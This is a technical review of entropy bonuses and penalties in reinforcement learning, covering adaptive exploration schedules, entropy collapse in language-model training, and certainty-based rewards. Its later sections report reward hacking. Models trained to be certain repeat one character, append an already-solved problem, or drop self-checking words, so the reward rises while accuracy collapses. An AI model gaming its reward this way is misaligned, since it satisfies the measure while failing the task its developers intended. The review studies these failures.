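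AES may help in a stable environment because prediction errors are often large early in training and shrink as the agent learns. The rule then lowers λ over time, as a decay schedule would. A control that fixes the coefficient at the average λ of each AES run would show how much the timing matters. The published comparisons instead use automatic tuning for SAC and standard constants for the other three algorithms.

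In an ablation averaged over tasks and types of drift, a fixed coefficient scored 0.78 and AES scored 0.84. A schedule that raised λ in direct proportion to the signal AES uses scored 0.76, so adjusting to the signal was not enough by itself. That schedule lacked both AES's square root and its accumulated average, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

The tests also don't measure the reward that agents lose to exploratory actions when the coefficient is high. Agents explored during training, but they were evaluated on their mean actions, without random noise. A robot that has to work while it keeps learning would lose this reward, especially when the environment is stable.

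### Using progress towards the goal as the signal

A designer can instead tie randomness to how well the agent is doing. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, remove the entropy bonus and set a minimum standard deviation for each action:

σ_min = σ₀ (1 − g)

g is the agent's recent return from the task's main goal divided by the highest possible return, and σ₀ is the minimum standard deviation at the start. With σ₀ = 0.5, an agent earning 20% of the highest possible return must keep a standard deviation of at least 0.4, while one earning 90% may reduce it to 0.05. For finite action sets, the method limits the gap between the network's highest and lowest action preferences, which guarantees every action a minimum probability.

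With σ₀ = 0.5, PPO solved all five of the researchers' difficult robot tasks, including one where a robot dog had to walk along a beam. Ordinary PPO learned to balance on the beam but stopped exploring before it learned to walk forward. On two tasks, PPO with a tuned entropy coefficient became more random again after its performance levelled off. Yan and colleagues suggest that it was collecting the entropy bonus by varying the movement of joints that mattered little for the behaviour it had settled on.

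They also found evidence against changing the entropy coefficient during training. The best fixed coefficient outperformed every hand-designed schedule they tried (linear, cosine and periodic restarts). It also beat population-based training, in which eight agents trained in parallel and the weaker ones copied and altered the coefficients of the stronger ones. They suspect changing the coefficient makes the agent's objective keep changing too. Applying similar schedules directly to the standard deviation worked much better, and cosine decay often matched their own method on individual tasks.

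The comparison somewhat favoured the fixed coefficient, because the researchers tuned it separately for each task, while every schedule started at 0.01 and ended near zero, and each agent in the population received only an eighth of the training experience. The tasks also did not change. Still, the results make it harder to assume that AES would beat a carefully tuned constant.

If the environment did change, g would raise σ_min in direct response to a drop in performance. A fall from 90% to 30% of the goal would raise it from 0.05 to 0.35 once the average return reflected the drop. But if the change permanently halved the highest return the agent could reach, σ_min would stay at 0.25 even after the agent had found the new best policy.

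The designer therefore needs a realistic, current estimate of the best possible return. In one test, the researchers multiplied their estimate by factors from 0.1 to 10. With factors of 0.1 and 0.25, the agents failed to learn useful behaviour on four of the five tasks, because they seemed to have reached the goal too early. With a factor of 10, g stayed low and the agents remained too random. The researchers recommend starting near the return of a good existing agent.

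### Exploring where something has changed

A higher entropy coefficient makes an agent more random everywhere, even if only one part of its environment has changed. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, use a bonus that is larger where the agent's predictions fail:

r′ = w₁ e_obs + w₂ e_rew + (1 − w₁ − w₂) r

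e_obs is the error in predicting the next observation, e_rew is half the squared error in predicting the reward, and r is the task reward. If a door in one room moves, the bonus rises around it and then fades as the model learns the door's new position.

The method was tested in a grid world without episodes, where green items were worth +1 and red items −1. Every 500,000 steps, either the colours of the items and background changed or the agent's view rotated by 90 degrees. Ordinary PPO coped fairly well with rotation but failed when the colours changed, although it recovered at once when the original colours returned. With the bonus, PPO also learned to cope with the new colours.

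The bonus weight in this experiment was 0.85, so a task reward of 1 counted for 0.15, and a prediction error of 0.2 counted for more than a green item. Steinparz and colleagues report that the agent explored little or not at all when the weight was too low, and did nothing but explore when it was too high. They recommend keeping the bonus and the task reward at roughly the same size.

Their observation model reduces the noisy-television problem by learning features that help identify which action the agent took. Random scenery doesn't help with this, so the features tend to leave it out. The reward model lacks this protection, so if an item gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random, the best prediction is 1, and e_rew stays at 0.5 for as long as the agent collects such items.

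The experiments also show that agents can face obstacles besides exploration. DQN, a Q-learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, failed to adapt even when only the rewards changed. It recovered from abrupt changes when the researchers restarted its exploration at the right moment and gave it a smaller memory, so that outdated experience was discarded sooner. Soft Q-learning, which always rewards entropy, tended to do better than DQN after the observations changed but did not match PPO. AES leaves old experience in memory after a change. If the memory holds a million steps, only 5% of it is new after 50,000 steps, however randomly the agent acts.

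### Detecting a change explicitly

Restarting exploration at the right moment requires a way to detect changes. Steinparz and colleagues cite work that combines Q-learning or policy-gradient methods with change detectors, and a method that compares several models of the environment and switches between policies. One common detector, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far a signal exceeds its normal level:

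S ← max( 0, S + error − normal level − margin )

Suppose the normal error is 1, the margin is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 5. If the error rises to 2 and stays there, S grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds on the eleventh step. A single error of 4 adds only 2.5, which disappears over the next five normal steps. An increase to 1.4 never triggers the alarm, because it stays within the margin. A smaller margin would catch it but cause more false alarms.

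Wang and colleagues prefer a continuous schedule because detectors add computation and design choices, and a sliding window requires choosing a length. The schedule could also be combined with a detector. If an alarm restarted the AES average, old quiet rounds would no longer hold λ down. In the earlier example, the first turbulent round after a restart would set λ to the ideal 0.5. Restarts would also divide training into the epochs that the proof needs, although each restart would add a startup term to the bound.

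All these signals miss a change that the agent never encounters, such as an improvement in an action it has stopped trying. The agent therefore has to keep trying neglected actions even during quiet periods. In the two-action problem, acting uniformly at random on 1% of steps loses about 50 in reward over 10,000 quiet steps, and the agent takes about 200 steps to find a change after it happens.

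## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning of language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning setting for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. The episode ends when the model generates the end token or reaches a length limit, often after thousands of tokens. The reward is usually zero until then. For maths problems, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The discount factor is usually 1.

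The next state is always the previous text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The environment doesn't change over time or disturb the agent's actions, so the main reason to keep entropy high is exploration. A model has to write a new kind of solution before a reward can reinforce it.

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each problem and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer receives that advantage. If two of eight answers are right, each token in a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each token in a wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

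A model that always writes the same answer stops learning, even if the answer is wrong. Shen (2025) proves a general version of this in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. The size of the expected reward's gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the answer, so the gradient approaches zero as the entropy does.

### Entropy collapse and its link to the score

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, using no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while test scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures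 were 94% and 93%.

One curve fitted the relation between the score R and the entropy H in each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, the score is 0.27 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 0.38 at 0.1 and 0.40 at zero, so almost no further gain is possible on this curve once entropy is nearly gone. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of models from the Qwen2.5 family and predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve.

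Cui and colleagues interpret this fit to mean that the model gains reward by losing entropy, up to a fixed ceiling of b − a. But a close fit doesn't show that low entropy causes the ceiling, because entropy and reward both change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues also note that other models and training on data from other policies have produced different patterns.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found such an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. The bonus coefficient rose while entropy was below this threshold and fell otherwise. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising without a lasting fall in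 entropy and overtook that of the run without a bonus.

Entropy also predicted the score poorly on most other tests. The rank correlation between entropy and score was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.09 on the MATH500 problem set and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A designer cannot tell from falling entropy alone whether the model is getting stuck or learning the task.

### Which tokens drive the collapse

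Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for the change in entropy in one state after a small update of size η. For the natural policy gradient, the version behind their remedies, it is

change in H ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), A(s, a) )

where A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance over the policy's choices. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already prefers also have the higher advantages. Suppose the model picks one token with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1. If only the likely token leads to a right answer, the covariance is 0.20 and entropy falls. If only the unlikely one does, the covariance is −0.20 and entropy rises. Pre-trained models usually have good instincts on easy problems, so the covariance is mostly positive.

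A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65.

Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, those in better-than-average answers. In a two-way choice, raising the likelier token's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while lowering it to 0.85 because the answer was wrong increases the entropy to 0.42. They therefore give positive-advantage tokens less weight in the loss, which lets them control entropy while keeping scores competitive.

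The limits on update size also affect entropy. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% since the answers were sampled. A token at 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28%, a change known as Clip-Higher, entropy stopped collapsing and even grew. Allowing larger decreases had the opposite effect, because unlikely tokens in wrong answers could lose more probability. Positive advantages are therefore not the only cause of the collapse. Less varied training data also made it worse, although a model trained on about 600 problems scored about as well as one trained on 17,000.

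### Too weak or too strong

The obvious remedy is a standard entropy bonus, which Cui and colleagues tried with four coefficients. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect on entropy. At 0.01, entropy exploded. At 0.005, entropy stayed steady, but the score was no better than in the other runs. A KL penalty towards the original model also steadied entropy but lowered the score.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded at step 40. Before training, the model had put nearly all its probability for the first word of an answer on a few sensible tokens. At step 40, the distribution was almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the model wrote meaningless strings. Entropy was high at almost every position, whereas in the original model it had been high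 mainly at words such as "then" that set the direction of an argument. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion, and 0.005 had kept entropy steady when Cui and colleagues trained a related model in a different setup.

### Invalid tokens and long answers

At most points in a sentence, only a few tokens make sense. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million.

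Putting a little probability on the invalid tokens raises entropy a lot because there are so many of them. Moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative adds about 0.06 nats, while spreading the same 1% evenly over 150,000 invalid tokens adds about 0.18. An entropy bonus therefore gives about three times as much reward for exploring useless tokens as for exploring a sensible one.

Hu and colleagues measure the pressure from an entropy bonus by summing a factor from the entropy gradient over all unlikely tokens. The sum is very large, but it overstates the effect on the model because a softmax multiplies each token's factor by its probability, which is small for these tokens. They call the sum a diagnostic and acknowledge that the actual update depends on more than this factor.

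A simple calculation shows when the tail starts to matter. Suppose one token is valid, 150,000 are not, and an invalid token ruins the answer. Ruining it loses c in expected reward, where c is the chance that the answer would otherwise have been right. If the bonus counts only the entropy of the current choice, the best policy gives the invalid tokens a total probability of about

150,000 × exp(−c/α)

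as long as the result is small. For a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, c is 0.2. At α = 0.008, the invalid probability is 0.0002% per token, and an answer of 8,000 tokens has a 98% chance of containing none. At α = 0.01, the invalid probability is 0.03%, and that chance falls to 8%. A 25% increase in the coefficient is enough to turn a harmless bonus into a ruinous one.

The problem can also make itself worse. As invalid tokens ruin more answers, the chance of being right falls, so another invalid token lowers the expected reward by less and the best policy allows more of them. This would help explain why entropy can explode so suddenly. The calculation leaves out GRPO's reward rescaling, so the exact thresholds don't apply to real training runs.

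Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, make the same argument about length. If each token has a probability ε of being invalid, an answer of T tokens stays clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ:

| Invalid probability per token | 32 tokens | 512 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 95% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 60% | 0.03% |

The table exaggerates the damage in some cases, because a model can sometimes recover from a stray token and an answer without stray tokens can still be wrong. But it shows why noise that is harmless in a short answer may ruin a long one.

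Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different limits on answer length. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved the score. With a limit of 512, even 0.0001 no longer helped. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

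On the MATH problem set, a mild bonus helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient hurt at limits of 4,096 and above. The harm from a mild bonus was small. In the main comparison, with α = 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 56.6% with the bonus and 57.0% without it. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bonus raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Only the results for larger coefficients fit the strong claim that an entropy bonus makes long reasoning impossible.

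### In the loss or in the return

All these experiments add entropy only to the training loss, which is policy-step regularisation. Adding entropy to the reward, so that it is summed into the return, would be much more dangerous here.

Suppose α is 0.001 and the length limit is 8,000 tokens. A correct answer of that length with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token receives a reward of 1 for correctness and 2.4 for entropy. A model that picks every token uniformly at random has an entropy of 11.9 nats per token and receives about 95. Gibberish therefore receives far more reward than the correct answer, because the model can choose tokens freely even though it has no hope of solving the task. For the correct answer to receive more, α would have to be below about 0.00001.

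An entropy reward would also discourage the model from stopping. At α = 0.002 and 0.3 nats per token, another 1,000 tokens would add 0.6 to the total reward, more than half the reward for a correct answer. This is another case of reward inflation. A summed KL penalty can have the opposite effect and encourage the model to stop early.

Shen's theoretical result concerns this summed version. If only one answer is optimal, the bound on the reward lost to entropy includes the term αT log|A|. This is the earlier bound for finite action sets, with the length limit T in place of 1/(1 − γ). For α = 0.002 and T = 3,072, the values in one of Shen's experiments, the term is about 73. A correct answer earns at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also does not apply to the experiments, which add the entropy term to the loss and evaluate it on text the model has already sampled.

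Even so, a constant bonus in the loss can lengthen answers. In one of Shen's runs, entropy and length rose sharply together midway through training, and the model repeated its reasoning without scoring higher. Shen suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing, which could lengthen answers even without a reward for later tokens.

### Keeping the bonus away from the tail

The most direct remedy is to measure entropy only over plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues' method, trust region entropy (TRE), picks a small set of tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and rewards the entropy of the rescaled distribution. One version uses the two most likely tokens. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability, so the bonus disappears wherever a single token already has at least 99%.

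On Countdown, accuracy was 66.3% when the set contained the top two tokens and 65.0% when it contained the top ten. Raising the threshold of TRE-P from 99% to 99.9% lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, which supports the explanation that unlikely tokens cause the harm. However, a fixed set of two rewards the second token even where only one makes sense, and on Countdown the average probability of the model's top choice fell to about 0.67 in the middle of training. With TRE-P, this probability fluctuated early on but soon settled at about 0.9.

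Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts entropy in the same way and also applies the bonus only at the most uncertain positions in each answer. It then replaces the open-ended bonus with a penalty for leaving the starting level:

penalty = β ( H̄ − H₀ )²

Here H̄ is the average entropy over the selected tokens and positions, and H₀ is its value before training. The pressure to raise entropy weakens as H̄ approaches H₀ and reverses above it, so it does not drive an entropy explosion.

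Shen's method, AEnt, leaves the least likely tokens out of the entropy calculation and adjusts the bonus's coefficient to keep the entropy of the remaining tokens within a set range. In one setup, the coefficient rose when this entropy was below 0.15 nats and fell when it was above 0.24. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, an ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. AEnt's restricted entropy helped in both cases.

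With language models, however, AEnt cut off only the bottom 25% or 33% of the vocabulary. That leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the highest possible entropy from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so most of the tail remains. The adjustable coefficient may explain more of AEnt's stability than the restricted vocabulary does. In a direct comparison, a constant coefficient gave similar scores, but entropy and answer length grew uncontrollably.

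The table compares the three methods with training that uses no entropy bonus and training that uses an ordinary one. All scores are percentages. The AEnt figures are averages over six maths tests, and the SIREN figures are averages over five.

| Method and model | Test | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
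| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five maths tests | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Six maths tests | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Six maths tests | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

The ordinary bonus changed scores by less than a point in every row, and the restricted versions raised them by about one to three points. SIREN's advantage was larger when the model answered each question many times and was graded on its most common answer, with an average of 54.6%, against 48.7% without a bonus. On AIME 2024 alone, it scored 43.3% and the best rival scored 36.7%, a difference of only two of the test's 30 problems.

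All three methods use the current model to determine which tokens are plausible. If a new solution requires a token outside that set, the bonus does not help raise that token's probability.

### Changing the updates instead of paying for entropy

Since a few tokens cause much of the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues limit the updates on those tokens instead of adding an entropy bonus. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of the total for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one. On seven maths tests, KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger. Entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run, but the researchers found no general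 relation between the entropy level they maintained and the score.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide how strongly to reinforce each token. They add this term to its advantage A:

min( αH, |A|/κ )

With α = 0.4 and κ = 2, a token with an entropy of 1 nat and an advantage of 1 gets an adjusted advantage of 1.4. If the advantage is −1, the adjusted value is −0.6, so the model still learns to avoid the token, but less strongly. An advantage of zero stays zero, so a token gets no bonus for entropy alone.

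The training code treats H as a fixed number, so the update does not directly push it up. The extra term can even have the opposite effect of an entropy bonus, because an uncertain token in a correct answer gets a larger boost, which makes the model more confident at that point. The term shrinks as the entropy falls.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO from 55.3% to 58.5% on MATH500. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, which indicates the range of problems the model can solve. That share rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, but it had been 66.7% before GRPO training. Results on a smaller Llama model were mixed. Removing the cap on the extra term lowered the average score from 52.0% to 48.5%.

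Tests by other groups are less favourable to both approaches. When Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 41.2% over five maths tests, while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov each averaged 39.3%. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run without any entropy method averaged 44.2%, against 43.0% for Clip-Cov, 44.5% for KL-Cov and 43.5% for Cheng and colleagues' method. Huang and colleagues, however, found that KL-Cov improved scores on MATH and Countdown by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Each group was promoting its own method and may have tuned the others less carefully, but gains of one or two points evidently don't always carry over to a different model or training setup. None of these tests covered TRE or AEnt.

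### Varying whole answers instead of single tokens

Hu and colleagues published their own remedy, Info-GRPO, in October 2026. For half of the 16 answers to each problem, they add a line to the prompt that names a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. The training objective adds

0.005 × ( 0.5 H(without seed) − H(with seed) )

The model gets a weak bonus for varied answers to the plain prompt and a stronger penalty for uncertainty when the prompt includes a seed number. Ideally, each seed comes to represent a different way of solving the problem, which the model then follows with confidence. If entropy is the same with and without the seed, the combined term is negative, so it favours certainty overall. At test time the model sees only the plain prompt.

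Average scores were higher than GRPO's on all four models, by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.5 on a distilled Qwen model and 2.9 on a distilled Llama. The small gain on Qwen2.5-7B is a reason for caution, because ordinary GRPO had already beaten all the other methods in that comparison.

### Explosions and multi-turn agents

Early research on language models concentrated on preventing entropy from falling. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (November 2026) studies runs in which the reward drops by more than half within 50 updates and stays down. Entropy rose sharply as these collapses began. Estimates of how much each token's update would change entropy, summed over training, tracked the measured entropy before the collapse, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95.

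Suppressing the tokens with the largest predicted increases in entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those with the largest predicted decreases hastened the collapse. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain tokens that lower entropy, so using them to remedy falling entropy could make this collapse worse. A designer has to know whether entropy is rising or falling before choosing which tokens to restrain.

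In a single project, training agents that use tools over several turns can lead to both entropy collapse and entropy explosion. In *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training language models on a small budget, a search agent's entropy collapsed in the first version, and the second and third versions ended in entropy explosions. Raising the upper clipping limit in the fourth version was not enough. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts.

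*Long-MDR* (October 2026) describes training for agents that research questions over many turns using text and images. It uses a stronger entropy bonus only when entropy keeps falling and reward has plateaued, since falling entropy alone may mean that the agent is learning. Training then returns to the last checkpoint before entropy collapsed and resumes with the stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Because both settings change at once, it is unclear how much the bonus contributes to any recovery.

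For such agents, the next state contains search results and web pages as well as the old text and the new token, and those results and pages can change during or after training. The trigger in *Long-MDR* is not designed to detect such changes. If a website changed its layout and the agent's reward dropped while its entropy stayed the same, neither of the trigger's conditions would hold, and the bonus would stay the same. A signal based on reward or prediction errors, like those in the schedules for changing environments, would be more likely to detect the change.

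## Rewarding language models for low entropy

Checked rewards require an answer key or a set of tests, and many tasks have neither. In 2025, several groups trained language models without checked rewards by rewarding a model for being certain of what it writes. This penalizes entropy, and the penalty is often the whole reward, so a model can become less accurate without losing any reward. The methods rely on the fact that, before this training, models tend to be more certain when they are right than when they are wrong.

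### Three measures of certainty

The simplest measure averages the policy entropy over the T tokens of an answer and makes it negative:

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this token-level entropy as the only reward.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty instead, in a method called Intuitor:

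r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U‖pₜ)

Self-certainty is KL(U‖p), where U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and p is the model's next-token distribution. Entropy and self-certainty can rank distributions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give an entropy of 0.71 and a self-certainty of 2.42. Self-certainty is higher in the second case, even though two tokens are almost equally likely, because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Rewarding it therefore mostly rewards making unlikely tokens even less likely.

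The third measure compares whole answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If eight answers fall into groups of five, two and one, this "semantic entropy" is 0.90 nats. If all eight agree, it is zero, whether or not they are right. The model can still vary its wording and its reasoning without a penalty.

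Most of these methods train with GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group. In a group of two, answers with rewards of 0.300 and 0.301 therefore get advantages of −1 and 1, as they would if the gap were a thousand times larger. So training keeps pushing the model towards certainty just as strongly when its answers are almost equally certain.

### Early gains

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-7B with negative entropy as its only reward. The model matched or beat versions trained by GRPO and another standard algorithm on 60,000 labelled examples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for low semantic entropy raised its score on maths tests from 33.7% to 51.6%.

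Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. Rewarding self-certainty raised its MATH500 score from 54.4% to 61.2%, while GRPO with the correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rewarding self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with the correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

Part of the improvement comes from better formatting. In the experiments of Prabhudesai and colleagues, the entropy reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, and a reward only for formatting the answer correctly raised it to 15.6%. The model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems, though it did not see the answers during training. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was the only benchmark with separate training problems. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of six models, and by more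 than a point for only one.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores usually rose for about 20 training steps, mainly because the models followed instructions better. Scores then fell, sometimes below their starting level. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large gains from a single unlabelled example and attributes them to the model reorganising what it already knows, since the model received no new information. A later version of the paper also reports gains in a 7-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on decontaminated data to rule out leaked test problems as the cause.

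Raising entropy may also produce such gains. Wang discusses an experiment in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* in which a bonus for higher entropy, with no reward for right answers, improved the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4%. Certainty rewards also improve this model. If both raising and lowering entropy help, a gain on this model is weak evidence for the value of certainty.

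### Sharpening what the model already favours

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the later losses as sharpening: training makes the model's favourite answers more likely, right or wrong. Their main example is majority voting, which pays 1 for an answer that matches the most common one in the group and 0 for any other. Let p be the total probability of the majority answer and β the weight of a KL penalty towards the current model. Fully optimising this reward changes p to

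p′ = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its errors are scattered, it will learn to give the right answer every time. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one only 35%, it will learn to give that wrong answer every time.

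To test this account, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using the average log probability of the tokens it wrote as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the initial most likely answer more likely.

Training on one problem can still help with another. In six further runs, the answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong, yet the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. The same two had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

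### Certainty without correctness

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with self-certainty as the reward. The reward rose while accuracy on maths validation problems fell to zero.

A model can become more certain by repeating itself, because text that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for low token entropy, and after a few updates it wrote the same character whatever the prompt. A model that gives one fixed answer to every question also has zero entropy, whether entropy is measured over tokens or over answers.

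A model can also raise this reward by using stock phrasing. *No Free Lunch* reports that high-entropy connecting words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer during training. Dropping these words raises the reward but may also remove the steps in which the model checks or corrects itself.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its average certainty, and its accuracy collapsed. When they measured self-certainty with the model in training instead, it did not learn to do this. Intuitor normally measures self-certainty this second way, but the later runs by Lu and colleagues still collapsed.

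### Collapse in code reasoning

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested rewards for certainty on programming problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 6,753 problems, with 16 sampled answers per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. GRPO with real test cases reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps. With a reward for low token entropy, accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30, then fell and settled at 13.9% by step 160. Answers had grown from 7,290 to about 8,100 tokens, and entropy was close to zero.

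The table compares this run with others that used the same reward but each differed from it in one setting. The runs varied in length.

| Setting | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 answers per problem | 16.6% | 13.9% | about 8,100 |
| 12 answers per problem | 15.4% | 12.9% | under 1,400 |
| 8 answers per problem | 14.9% | 13.1% | under 1,400 |
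| KL penalty of 0.005 | 16.0% | 12.7% | about 1,040 |
| Three training passes over each batch | 15.8% | 8.3% | about 8,170 |

The KL penalty did not prevent the decline. The worst result came from training on each batch of answers three times instead of once. GRPO also used three passes, with a different clipping limit, and ended at 17.7%. More passes therefore speed up whatever the reward encourages and are not harmful in themselves.

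Whether answers collapse toward short or long is less certain than the table suggests. Jin, Zhao and colleagues propose that it depends on the strength of the learning signal, which changes with the number of samples. But they report in their main text that all four certainty rewards shortened answers, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Answers also ended up short at every sampling temperature they compared. Both experiments used 16 answers per problem, the setting that produced long answers in the table. Small differences between runs may be enough to determine whether a model's answers become short or long.

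Rewarding self-certainty shortened answers to fewer than 650 tokens and led to a larger loss of accuracy, from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200. Training also raised self-certainty for both correct and incorrect programs, so it distinguished between them less well than it did after GRPO.

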